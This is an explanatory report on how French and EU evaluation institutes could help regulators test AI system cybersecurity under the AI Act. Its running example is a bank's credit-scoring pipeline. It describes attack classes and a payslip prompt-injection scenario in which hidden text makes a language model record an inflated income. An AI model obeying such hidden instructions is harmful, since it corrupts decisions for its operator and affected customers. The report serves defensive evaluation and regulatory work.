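# Supporting AI regulators with evaluation methods, tools and certification for AI cybersecurity

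## Evaluation institutes, regulators and the cybersecurity of AI systems

An AI evaluation institute is a public body that tests AI models and the systems built on them, and develops methods for doing so. Most have no power to impose sanctions. France's institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), opened in early 2025. It joined an international network that had ten institutes, according to the French national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE, 2025). The participating countries included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya.

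Unlike an evaluation institute, a regulator can demand information from a company, order it to correct a product, or impose a penalty. In EU product law, such a regulator is called a market surveillance authority. Regulators need help with testing because AI laws now contain technical requirements. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, and a regulator can rarely tell from paperwork alone whether a system does.

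Certification bodies have a different role. They are independent of the maker and, after an evaluation, formally attest that a specific product meets defined requirements.

If an institute runs 200 attacks on a system and 6 succeed, that measurement holds for those attacks under those conditions. Whether the result is acceptable in a product on the market is a legal decision for the regulator, who has to weigh what people use the system for and how a successful attack would harm them. A certification body can issue a certificate only if someone has decided in advance which result counts as a pass. A regulator that adopts the institute's figure as a verdict is leaving the decision to a body that has no mandate to make it.

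A hypothetical French bank scores loan applications automatically. Applicants upload payslips, tax notices and bank statements. A language model extracts figures such as income and existing debt from these documents, a second model turns the figures into a credit score, and the bank's loan software acts on the score. The AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the French banking supervisor, ACPR (2026). The bank's supervisor will want to know whether an applicant can manipulate the score. It can order the bank to answer, but to check the answer it needs someone who can competently attack the system and report the results.

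### INESIA and its members

Clara Chappaz, then Secretary of State for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Affairs, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025. The Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works under the Prime Minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), part of the economy ministry, steer the institute. LNE listed three missions at the launch: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. By December 2026 the wording had changed slightly. *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, an account of the institute's scientific day by the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, lists the tasks as studying the behaviour of advanced AI, developing methods to test it, helping to apply regulation and limiting large-scale risks.

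INESIA brings together four existing bodies without creating a new legal structure, according to Campus France's *Chercheuse en intelligence artificielle*. It is therefore a name for joint work under common steering, and a regulator that wants a test done will in practice have to deal with one or more of the members.

ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, contributes knowledge of attackers and of how to examine a product's defences. It is also the body that certifies the security of IT products in France, so the measuring institute has a member that already certifies products in a separate role. ANSSI had worked on AI with the other members before the institute produced anything. Its *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), a high-level analysis of cyber risks prepared for the Paris AI summit, drew on experts from Inria, LNE and PEReN, as well as from the data protection authority CNIL and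 the defence ministry's AI agency. The German and Canadian cybersecurity authorities were among the co-signatories of the English version.

In September 2026 Inria, France's national computer science institute, launched a 13.5 million euro research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. According to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), the programme is part of France 2030, the state's investment plan. Inria also helps regulators directly. Satellifacts' *Arcom : convention cadre avec l'Inria* (2026) reported that Inria's head signed a framework agreement in October 2026 with Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online platforms, to develop scientific expertise for Arcom's work.

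LNE contributes expertise in measurement, having specialised in AI metrology for more than 15 years. It reports having carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language processing, image processing and robotics. That total covers evaluations in general, so it does not show how much experience LNE has in testing systems against an attacker. PEReN, the state's centre of expertise for digital regulation, is the member whose everyday work is closest to that of regulators, since its data scientists and engineers already give technical support to authorities that oversee online platforms.

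Demand for this kind of expertise seems to be growing faster than methods are being settled. In August 2026, ANSSI was receiving many requests to assess products and systems containing AI, and it sought an outside contractor to give a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). ANSSI has long experience of certifying conventional products, but it evidently did not think that experience was enough by itself.

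### What counts as the cybersecurity of an AI system

A regulator and an institute need to agree on what they are testing, and ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* offers a working definition. Starting from ordinary IT security, it defines the cybersecurity of an AI system as the study of the system's vulnerabilities and the measures that remedy them, with the aim of guaranteeing three properties against an attacker. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn what the system holds, integrity means that nobody can alter it without authorisation, and availability means that it works when its users need it. A system counts as an AI system if at least one of its components implements a model obtained by statistical learning from training data.

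A weakness can lie in a single component, in the architecture that links the components, or in the way the whole system is integrated into a larger information system. In the bank's case, a weak component would be a language model that follows instructions contained in a payslip. A weak architecture would pass the extracted income to the scoring model without checking it against another source. The integration would be weak if the document reader ran under an account with permission to change customer records.

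ANSSI adds that the consequences of a flaw in a model, and the remedies for it, must be considered at all three levels. Test results can therefore differ between the model and the system. The bank may be unable to make its language model immune to hidden instructions, but it can compare the extracted income with the tax notice and remove the model's permission to write to the database. The model would then fail a test that the system passes. The reverse also happens when a system relies too much on a model that passes its own tests.

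The definition also covers the access and knowledge an attacker may have. Access may be partial, through a programming interface, or complete, down to the hardware. An attacker may know only the model's architecture, or which public model it started from, or may know everything about it. Some attackers can see intermediate states as well as outputs, and some can read or write part of the training data. A loan applicant who submits documents and learns the decision has close to the least access and knowledge, while an employee of the firm that supplied the model may have close to the most. Calling the bank's system "secure" therefore means little without specifying which of these attackers the bank is defending against.

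In conventional software, a supply-chain attack reaches the customer through a compromised component from a supplier, such as a code library. The behaviour of a learned model depends on its training data as well as its code, so someone who tampers with the data can change the finished product without touching the bank's servers or software. ANSSI therefore treats the training phase as part of the supply chain for a system in service, and holds that compromised training data imply a compromised model and a compromised system.

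That is a sensible working rule, because it is hard to show from the outside that tampering had no effect. It is too strong if taken literally, since a few altered records may leave a model's behaviour unchanged. If the bank buys a language model and adjusts it on its own past loan files, the chain runs back to both the vendor's data and the bank's archive, and an evaluator who looks only at the finished system will miss part of it. Another reason to look at training is that the data are often sensitive, and those loan files need protection during training.

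### The line between safety and security

ANSSI's definition of cybersecurity excludes a model's reliability and performance. It classes wrong answers and "hallucinations" (fluent statements with no basis in fact) as matters of *sûreté de fonctionnement*, or safety, which covers faults that occur without malicious intent, whereas cybersecurity deals with attacks. It is a safety fault if the bank's model misreads a blurred payslip, but a security fault if an applicant puts text in the payslip that makes the model report twice the true income, even if both lead to the same wrong figure in the bank's database.

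ANSSI tests the line on three cases in which a safety fault ends up harming security.

The first system sorts an organisation's office documents by how sensitive they are to the business. If the model makes an error, even one no attacker caused, the organisation may apply protection rules that are too weak and expose confidential documents to people who should not see them. The second system is an assistant that writes source code for an organisation's developers. A faulty model may produce vulnerable code, which the developers put into live applications and an attacker may later exploit. The third system turns requests in everyday language into firewall rules. Rules that are too permissive may go directly into the organisation's firewall management system, and an attacker can use the gap to get in.

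In all three cases, the model fails by itself, and the failure then harms security. ANSSI says it will address such risks only as failures with an indirect effect on cybersecurity. It treats a probe that detects intrusions separately. Because the probe's purpose is cybersecurity, poor accuracy is a security matter for its users, and ANSSI assigns this case to its work on cybersecurity through AI.

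The distinction works reasonably well as a division of labour, but it depends on the cause of an error, and a tester usually sees the error before its cause. Someone could also make any of the three systems fail deliberately. An employee who wants to take files out of the building might craft a document so that the classifier marks it as harmless, and the same misclassification would then fall within ANSSI's definition. A tester therefore has to record how an error came about, and a regulator who asks only for a "security test" of a coding assistant may get a report that leaves out how often it writes vulnerable code when no one is attacking it.

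The cases also differ in how much chance people have to catch an error before it causes damage. Developers can review code before they use it, whereas ANSSI's firewall rules may take effect without review. Two models with the same error rate can therefore pose very different risks, which is another reason to test the system and its surroundings together.

For the bank, a cybersecurity evaluation will establish how hard it is for someone to corrupt its credit scores, steal them or stop the service, but not whether the scores are accurate or fair. A forged payslip is harder to classify. It involves an attacker, but a forgery good enough to deceive an experienced loan officer exploits the bank's reliance on documents, which fixing the model would not change.

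### The main classes of attack

Five classes of attack recur in the rest of the subject.

| Class | What the attacker does | Result in the bank's system |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a model in service gives a wrong output | The reader takes a false income from a scan that a clerk would read correctly |
| Poisoning | Alters the training data or training process so that the resulting model misbehaves | The scoring model learns to favour a certain kind of applicant |
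| Data extraction | Uses a model to recover confidential data from its training or from the system around it | An outsider learns details of earlier customers |
| Model theft | Copies a model, by taking its parameters or by rebuilding it from its answers | A fraudster owns a working copy of the scoring model |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in content that a language model reads, to make it act against its operator's wishes | The reader reports an income that the hidden text dictated |

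Evasion and prompt injection both arrive through the input but exploit different weaknesses, although people sometimes treat prompt injection as a form of evasion. Evasion exploits the gap between what a model has learned to recognise and what is there. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the applicant's document as the same kind of text, with no dependable barrier between them. Attackers can also combine methods. A fraudster with a stolen copy of the scoring model can test evasions on it privately for as long as it takes, so the bank sees only the attempt that works.

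These classes correspond fairly well to the properties that ANSSI considers at risk from flaws specific to AI models. Poisoning threatens the integrity of the training data. Data extraction threatens their confidentiality, and ANSSI explicitly includes an attacker who only has access to the model. Model theft threatens the confidentiality of the model in service. ANSSI also lists the confidentiality of the data the system handles in use and of its results, as well as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of any application connected to it. Prompt injection can do the most damage to these connected applications, if the language model can act on other software.

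For the system's result, the list includes confidentiality but omits integrity, even though evasion produces a corrupted result, the outcome a bank would fear most. Evasion can be covered under the integrity of the model or of the connected loan software, and the general definition clearly covers it because an attacker is present. Still, anyone who draws up test requirements from the list should explicitly add the integrity of results.

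### Three questions about AI and cybersecurity

"AI and cybersecurity" covers at least three subjects. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* separates the security of AI systems themselves, the use of AI by defenders ("cybersecurity through AI"), and the use of AI by attackers ("cybersecurity in the face of AI"). CERT-FR (2026), the threat analysis by ANSSI's incident response centre, divides the subject of generative AI in much the same way, treating it as a tool for improving security, a tool that attackers misuse to improve their attacks, and a target.

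Whether a model can help attackers and whether a system that uses it is secure are largely independent questions. A model can be excellent at finding flaws in other people's software and still follow an instruction hidden in a payslip, while a small scoring model that is no use to a hacker may be easy to evade. To find out whether a model helps attackers, testers give it offensive tasks against other systems and count how many it completes. To find out whether a bank's system is secure, testers attack that system and measure how often they succeed. A high score indicates a risk of misuse in the first test and weak protection in the second, and neither test can replace the other.

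Most of the work INESIA presented at its scientific day on 7 December 2026 concerned help to attackers and other risks to national security. The institute released its first publications that day, which Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) contrasts with France's position far behind the United States and China in building models. According to ANSSI, the work had four strands. The cybersecurity strand measured how far AI models can contribute to an attack on an information system. A second strand, on chemical, biological and similar risks, measured the sensitive biology and chemistry knowledge that models share. A third, on information manipulation, measured models' positions on competing narratives in public debate. The fourth covered AI agents, but its description repeats that of the cybersecurity strand word for word, apparently by mistake, so its content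 is unclear.

ANSSI, Inria and PEReN also published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. It starts from the premise that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematical problems and carry out complex technical tasks. ANSSI notes that these abilities could help defenders find vulnerabilities quickly. Marchive (2026), in *IA et sécurité*, described the institute's subject as the risks advanced AI poses to national security, with frontier models speeding up automated attacks.

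There are good reasons for that priority. An EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which the Council of the European Union circulated in July 2026, notes that open-source models keep improving and narrowing the gap with the best models, and predicts that frontier capabilities will become increasingly accessible to criminals. The work is also relevant to regulation, because the AI Act covers systemic risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, including cyber misuse. ANSSI says that INESIA's work supports the Act's implementation at European level, but a different part of the Act governs the bank. The supervisor of a credit-scoring system gains experienced testers, some techniques and perhaps advice on deploying agents, since ANSSI says the work informs its security recommendations on agents. The work does not provide a method for deciding whether the bank's document reader is adequately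 protected.

INESIA's orientations for 2027, presented on the same day, leave this open. The five orientations are stronger evaluation methods, French expertise in adversarial methods, follow-up of incident diagnosis, closer ties with the country's other AI evaluators, and more technical cooperation with the international network of institutes. Testing the bank's system would require expertise in adversarial methods. None of the five orientations mentions certification or tools for regulators.

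### Evaluation, conformity assessment and certification

A concern about security can lead to three procedures that people tend to confuse in everyday usage. One is evaluation, in which evaluators examine a system using a stated method and report their findings. An evaluation may be a week of attacks on a prototype or a long study of a finished product, and it has no legal effect unless a law or contract gives it one. An institute can publish an evaluation without concluding whether the product is lawful.

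Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the law and the product, either the maker or an outside body carries it out. For credit scoring, the AI Act leaves it to the provider, so if the bank developed the system itself, it would check its own work, assemble the documentation and declare that the system conforms. The regulator may test that declaration later. It is most likely to need an institute's help then, because the only existing evidence comes from the provider, which has an interest in the outcome.

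In certification, an independent body evaluates a defined object and formally states that it meets defined requirements. The rules for issuing certificates form a scheme, which sets out the requirements, the method, the approved laboratories, how long a certificate lasts and when the body must withdraw it. A company may seek certification voluntarily, for its customers, when no law requires it. Certification overlaps with conformity assessment where the law requires an outside body to do the assessment, since this can also result in a certificate. The EU's general rules in this area are under revision, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, the European cybersecurity certification framework and the security of the ICT supply chain.

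Suppose the vendor of the bank's language model holds a certificate for the model's resistance to prompt injection. The certificate covers only the version and configuration that the laboratory examined. The bank has since fine-tuned the model on its own loan files and connected it to a scoring model and a customer database that the laboratory did not examine. The bank could cite the certificate in its conformity assessment as evidence about one component, but it would still have to show that the assembled system meets the legal requirement, and a supervisor with doubts could ask for an evaluation of the whole system.

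## Turning a legal requirement into a question that can be tested

The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for the bank's system fits into one sentence, but a laboratory could not test it as written. The system must resist manipulation by outsiders. The law leaves open which outsiders, how hard they try, and what counts as a manipulated result. Someone has to settle these points before testing starts, which takes six steps:

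1. Legal duty: find the words of the law that bind this provider on this date.
2. Security claim: turn them into a statement about the system that could prove false.
3. Assumed attacker: describe who attacks, with what access, knowledge and effort.
4. Observable failure: define an event that two testers would record in the same way.
5. Evidence needed: list the documents, records and test results that would show whether the failure occurs.
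6. Decision rule: write down what the regulator will conclude from each possible result.

A team that starts with the evidence tends to pick a test it already knows how to run and then look for a legal duty to match. The decision rule comes last in the list, but the regulator has to fix it before anyone runs a test. Otherwise the provider can dismiss successful attacks as unrealistic, and the regulator can make the standard stricter after seeing the results.

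### The duties in the AI Act

Article 15(5) contains the duty for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, such a system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, must choose technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, these include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

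- data poisoning
- poisoning of pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion)
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Resilience is a property of the system, and a tester can show that it is missing with a successful attack. To find out whether the provider has measures against poisoning, a tester can check its files and settings. A provider can therefore have a measure for every item on the list and still run a system that applicants easily fool.

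Prompt injection is not on the list, although it is the most obvious threat to the bank's document reader. A hidden instruction arguably counts as an input designed to make the model err. Even if a court disagreed, the general duty would apply, because the applicant alters an output by exploiting a vulnerability. The word "unauthorised" also needs interpretation. The bank authorises applicants to upload documents but not to dictate what income the model records, so a cheating applicant counts as unauthorised. An employee who sabotages the training data is harder to classify, since an employee is not obviously a third party.

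The Act is more specific about accuracy. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. Article 15 does not require providers to declare how often attacks succeed.

Article 55 sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU market, and the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. As INNOQ's *Article 55* summarises, providers must evaluate the model under standardised protocols, including documented adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties mostly concern misuse,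 theft and sabotage of the model, so even if the bank's vendor complies fully, the supervisor still knows very little about what happens when an applicant tampers with a payslip.

### What a regulator can demand to see

Article 74 makes the financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems that banks use in direct connection with their financial services, although a member state may choose another body. The French government proposed ACPR, but Parliament had not confirmed the choice by July 2026, according to ACPR's *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026).

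Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers must give the authority full access to their documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its tasks require. Access can be remote, for example through a programming interface. The conditions for source code are stricter: the authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess conformity. It must also have exhausted the tests, audits and checks that are possible with the provider's data and documentation, or have found them insufficient. An authority that asks for source code at the start of an investigation will probably be refused, so it should record what it tried first and why that was not enough.

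Source code also reveals less about an AI system than about ordinary software. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which Article 74 does not mention. The article allows live testing only indirectly, through general powers in EU market surveillance law to inspect products and take samples. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the Commission's AI Office an express power to order operators to provide access to their AI systems, but it gave national authorities no equivalent power. A bank could use this difference to delay a live test, so the supervisor would do well to agree on test access early.

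The bank may not have all the evidence. The amended Article 25(4) requires the bank and its vendor to specify in writing what information and technical access the vendor will provide. If the supervisor still cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. Within 30 days, the office must supply the information it considers relevant, according to the text of Article 75 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

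Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can do so when the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office may demand access to a model through a programming interface or to its source code, and that providers that refuse face fines. A draft of the procedural rules also covered access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

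### When the duties apply

In the Omnibus, legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

A high-risk system already in service before these dates falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. If the bank launches its system in 2026 and does not significantly change its design, Article 15 may never apply to it. Replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change, but retraining the scoring model on new loan files might not. The supervisor should therefore ask for the launch date and the change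 log first.

Regulators can act before December 2027. ACPR considers that existing financial rules, which apply whatever technology a bank uses, give it authority over AI systems that create risks for a bank's soundness or its customers. As of July 2026, it had not used that authority. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already sets cybersecurity rules for the financial sector. A supervisor can therefore question the bank about its document reader today, but cannot yet find a breach of Article 15.

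The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover and, ultimately, have a model withdrawn from the market.

A bank and its supervisor could also use the remaining time to practise all six steps in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision, before much depends on the outcome. Each member state must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027. ACPR is already developing an audit method with cybersecurity and privacy as one of four priorities, and it expects support from PEReN, ANSSI and INESIA, among others.

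### What standards add

Standards can make the word "appropriate" more concrete. If a provider applies a harmonised standard, the law presumes that the provider meets the matching requirement. The presumption starts only when the EU's Official Journal publishes the standard's reference.

For Article 15(5), the candidate is prEN 18282, a draft by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The public enquiry ran until 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. Under a temporary procedure for AI standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the bodies can skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive and leave the comments for the next version. That saves time, but the first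 edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Formal approval of EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, closed in June 2026, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as not harmonised.

The draft cybersecurity standard covers each item in Article 15(5) and divides the measures into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Its chapter on testing deals with red-team exercises, acceptance criteria and what the attacker is assumed to know. The draft also defines prompt injection through documents, the method used in the payslip attack. However, the threats specific to generative AI get only about a page, and the acceptance criteria get less. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria", but a passage that short can hardly set separate thresholds for credit scoring, medical devices and other uses.

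Under one rule in the draft, a provider that cannot reasonably attain a protective technique may use alternative measures if it can justify them in the technical documentation. A regulator can read the justification and find it weak, but can run a test attack only on the measures themselves.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems as EN 304 223. One requires developers to test the security of their models and systems before release. An assessor can confirm from the records that a test took place, but someone has to repeat part of it to find out whether it was demanding. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, so providers should not count on ETSI's document for a presumption of conformity.

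### The bank's system in six steps

The bank built its system in-house around the vendor's language model and runs it under its own name, which makes the bank the provider. Suppose applicants upload their documents through a website, and the loan software automatically approves small consumer loans if the score is high enough. Clerks handle the other applications. The bank puts the system into service in early 2028, after the Act's high-risk duties have begun to apply.

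Draft Commission guidelines, which ACPR summarises, treat several AI systems as one when together they can significantly influence a decision about a person. The guidelines would therefore not support an objection from the bank that the language model only prepares data and plays no part in credit scoring. ACPR also reported that it was still uncertain whether linear and logistic regression, simple statistical methods, count as AI under the Act. If the bank's scoring model uses one of these methods, the supervisor's case depends more on the language model.

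The legal duty in this example is the part of Article 15(5) about altering outputs. The rest of Article 15(5) needs separate questions, because an attacker can copy customer data without changing any credit score.

A suitable security claim would be that instructions hidden in an uploaded document do not change the income, debt or score that the system records. It covers the whole system, from the upload to the loan decision, and a single counterexample can refute it. "The bank uses state-of-the-art protection against prompt injection" would be a poor claim, because no result on the test bench could contradict it.

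A dishonest broker who prepares applications for many customers is more dangerous than a single applicant who wants a loan, because the broker can work for weeks on one technique and reuse it. The supervisor might assume that the broker can use the website like any customer, learns only whether the bank grants the loan, and has no help from inside the bank. It might also assume that the broker knows which public model the bank started from and can practise on a copy. Each of these assumptions changes the test. If the testers may not practise on a copy, for example, they will probably find fewer successful attacks than a real broker would.

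Testers can define the failure using pairs of documents, such as a clean payslip and one that looks the same to a clerk but contains a hidden instruction. The attack succeeds if the system reads the clean payslip correctly but records a higher income for the altered one. If it misreads both, the problem is ordinary unreliability. ETSI's technical report on security testing of AI calls a rule that produces such a verdict a "test oracle", according to KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus. The report covers learned components but not their integration with the rest of a system, so the bank's testers would have to extend the rule to the loan decision.

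The evidence includes the paired documents, the income and score recorded for each, and the final loan decision. Testers also need to note the exact versions of both models and the settings they used, so that others can repeat the test. The supervisor needs the bank to describe its other safeguards, such as comparing the payslip with the tax notice, and to provide any records of earlier attempts at manipulation.

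The decision rule has to cover attacks that partly succeed. The supervisor might order a correction if a hidden instruction leads to even one automatic approval that the clean document would not have received, because the broker could repeat the attack until someone noticed. If the reader records a false income but the tax notice exposes it and a clerk takes over, the supervisor might accept the system and ask for a better reader. If no attack works within the agreed effort, the supervisor has no grounds for an order on this point, but the test has not shown that the system is secure. The rule should also state what happens if the bank withholds records or the test breaks down, so that nobody mistakes an unfinished test for a pass.

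### Choosing between document review, inspection and live testing

The right method depends on what could prove the claim wrong. Documents are enough if the question is whether the bank considered a risk or adopted a procedure. Inspectors are needed to check whether the documents match the actual settings, access rights and working practices. Live testing is needed for behaviour that nobody can predict reliably from documents or inspection.

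| Question about the bank | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank consider tampering with its archive of loan files? | Document review | The answer should be in its risk analysis |
| Who can change the archive or the reader's settings? | Inspection | Actual access rights may differ from those on paper |
| Can a hidden instruction raise the recorded income? | Live test on a copy of the system | The answer depends on how the models and safeguards react |
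| Would staff notice a series of manipulated applications? | Exercise on the working service | The answer depends on people and monitoring tools |
| Has someone already poisoned the training data? | Inspection of data sources and change records, plus tests | Tests may find a planted weakness but can hardly rule one out |

Document review should usually come first because it takes few resources and shows testers which safeguards they need to get past. It also helps the supervisor meet the conditions for requesting source code later. But a supervisor with a specific suspicion about payslips should not spend six months reviewing documents when a few days of testing on a copy could confirm it.

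Testing a copy of the system protects real customers, but the copy has to include the tax-notice check and the bank's other safeguards. Testing the live service is riskier and requires invented applicants and a way to cancel any loan the system approves. It makes sense mainly for questions about detection and response, because no fraud team watches a copy.

### How the translation goes wrong

Teams often test what is easy to measure. The draft European standard defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and gives the example of artificial noise that misleads image recognition. A team with a tool for generating such noise could run it on thousands of scanned payslips and report a precise figure. The figure would be correct but of little use to the supervisor, because a dishonest applicant has no reason to keep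 the change small or to use noise when a line of hidden text might work better.

Testing the language model alone against a public collection of known injection attempts has a similar weakness. The test is quick and allows comparisons between vendors, but the result may not hold for the bank's whole system.

A supervisor can also end up checking paperwork instead of security. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists the existence of cybersecurity test evidence, such as penetration tests, as a yes-or-no item. A penetration test of the bank's website would count as a "yes" even if the testers never uploaded a payslip. The guide puts the strength and appropriateness of the protections on a separate list of matters that need assessment in context. The yes-or-no items are much easier to complete, so an overworked authority may check only those.

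The word "appropriate" is also a problem because, according to aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the Act does not clearly define Article 15's main terms. If nobody else defines them, the bank chooses its safeguards, describes the risks they cover and concludes that its protection is appropriate to those risks. This reasoning is circular, even though every document in the file may be in order. The supervisor can prevent this by specifying which attacker to assume, or at least by requiring the bank to defend its own choice of attacker before the test.

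### Whether the law should set a threshold

There are good reasons to keep numerical limits out of the Act. The same article covers credit scoring and medical devices, and an attack success rate that a bank could tolerate might be unacceptable in a hospital. Attack techniques also change faster than legislation. A 1% limit, for example, would mean nothing without a fixed set of attacks, and once lawmakers published that set, providers could train their models to resist exactly those attacks. According to the draft standard, defences are also more mature for some types of system than for others. A uniform limit could therefore be trivial to meet for one product and impossible for another.

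The main objection to open terms is that someone other than the legislator ends up deciding what they require. Credit-scoring providers assess their own conformity, so without a set threshold the bank in effect chooses its own. Two supervisors may then treat identical results differently, and either may struggle to defend a penalty in court. An evaluation institute's figure may also become the limit by default. Legislators postponed the duties in the Omnibus partly because standards were late, which is some evidence that open terms are hard to apply without further guidance.

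The objections to putting a number in the Act are convincing, but they do not justify leaving the threshold open until after a test. A supervisor could publish a description of the attacker and the failures it has in mind for automated lending, and require each bank to propose and justify a limit before testing begins. The supervisor could revise this description every year, which is hardly possible with an EU regulation. Banks would still disagree about the limit, and some would propose lenient limits, but the supervisor could compare the proposals and reject the outliers before any result was known.

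## Setting up the arrangement between the institute and the regulator

A supervisor that has written down its claim, its assumed attacker and its decision rule still needs people to run the attacks. Who employs them affects how much access they get, how soon they can start and how easily a company can accuse them of bias. Europe already has four arrangements: a technical unit inside the regulator, a pool of experts shared by several authorities, a separate institute, and a hired contractor. The EU is also preparing two forms of support.

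### Where the testers work

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) opened in Seville in April 2023. It belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, and helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The scientists and the investigators work in different departments of the same institution, so the Commission can use its legal powers to get answers to technical questions. In January 2025, for instance, it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system and access to some of the platform's technical interfaces.

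In-house testers learn what investigators need, and the regulator doesn't have to negotiate a contract before they start. But the same institution then measures the fault and sets the fine, so a company can argue that the testers reached the result the regulator needed for its case. An in-house unit also needs a steady flow of cases. A banking supervisor that has to run test attacks on a language model only twice a year would struggle to keep good testers or keep them in practice.

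France set up PEReN, a pool of shared experts, in 2020. In 2025 it joined CNIL, ANSSI and a research project led by Inria to develop software that tests whether AI models leak personal data. With a shared pool, each authority doesn't have to hire its own team, and the experts can apply what they learn in one case to the next. But if two regulators need the same experts at the same time, someone has to decide which goes first, and the other may have a legal deadline to meet.

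INESIA resembles a pool, but it also has its own research programme. This is useful to a regulator, because people who attack advanced models all year will probably be better at attacking a payslip reader than an inspector who does so only occasionally. However, national security dominates the programme, and a supervisor with concerns about a single bank has no obvious way to get its request prioritised. The supervisor would also have to sign its agreement with a member such as LNE or ANSSI rather than with INESIA itself.

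In the fourth arrangement, the regulator buys the work. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission opened a tender in May 2025 for technical help in assessing systemic risks. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* puts its value at 9.08 million euros across six lots, the second of which covers offensive cyber capabilities. On 5 November 2026, Capgemini (2026) announced that it would lead the consortium for that lot, with LNE and the consulting firm Wavestone. The consortium will model new kinds of cyberattack risk, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and carry out technical assessments on demand.

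A contractor can bring in specialists whom a public body could not hire at its own pay scales. The contractor has no power of its own to demand anything from a model provider, but Article 92 lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the tender relies partly on that article. But procurement is slow, and eighteen months passed between the tender and Capgemini's announcement, which came three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

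The consortium's independence also needs watching. Capgemini earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and in ActuIA in December 2024 the coordinator of France's national AI strategy named it among the firms spreading generative AI through French business. It may therefore have to assess a model that it also installs for clients. LNE could be working for both the AI Office and a French supervisor on related questions while also selling tests to industry. Neither case is improper if the organisation declares the conflict and assigns different people to the assessment, but the AI Office should ask about conflicts before each assessment, because a declaration made at the tender stage will soon be out of date.

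The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence act*, calls for contractors to run workshops with the AI Office that produce risk scenarios and "corresponding thresholds". Contractors can usefully calculate what a threshold would mean in practice, but if they also choose the threshold, a private firm has made part of the regulator's decision. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, suggests that the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before the most capable models reach the EU market, though the contract alone cannot create that duty. The contract also does not help the bank's supervisor, because it covers what general-purpose models can do to other systems.

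### Support from the EU

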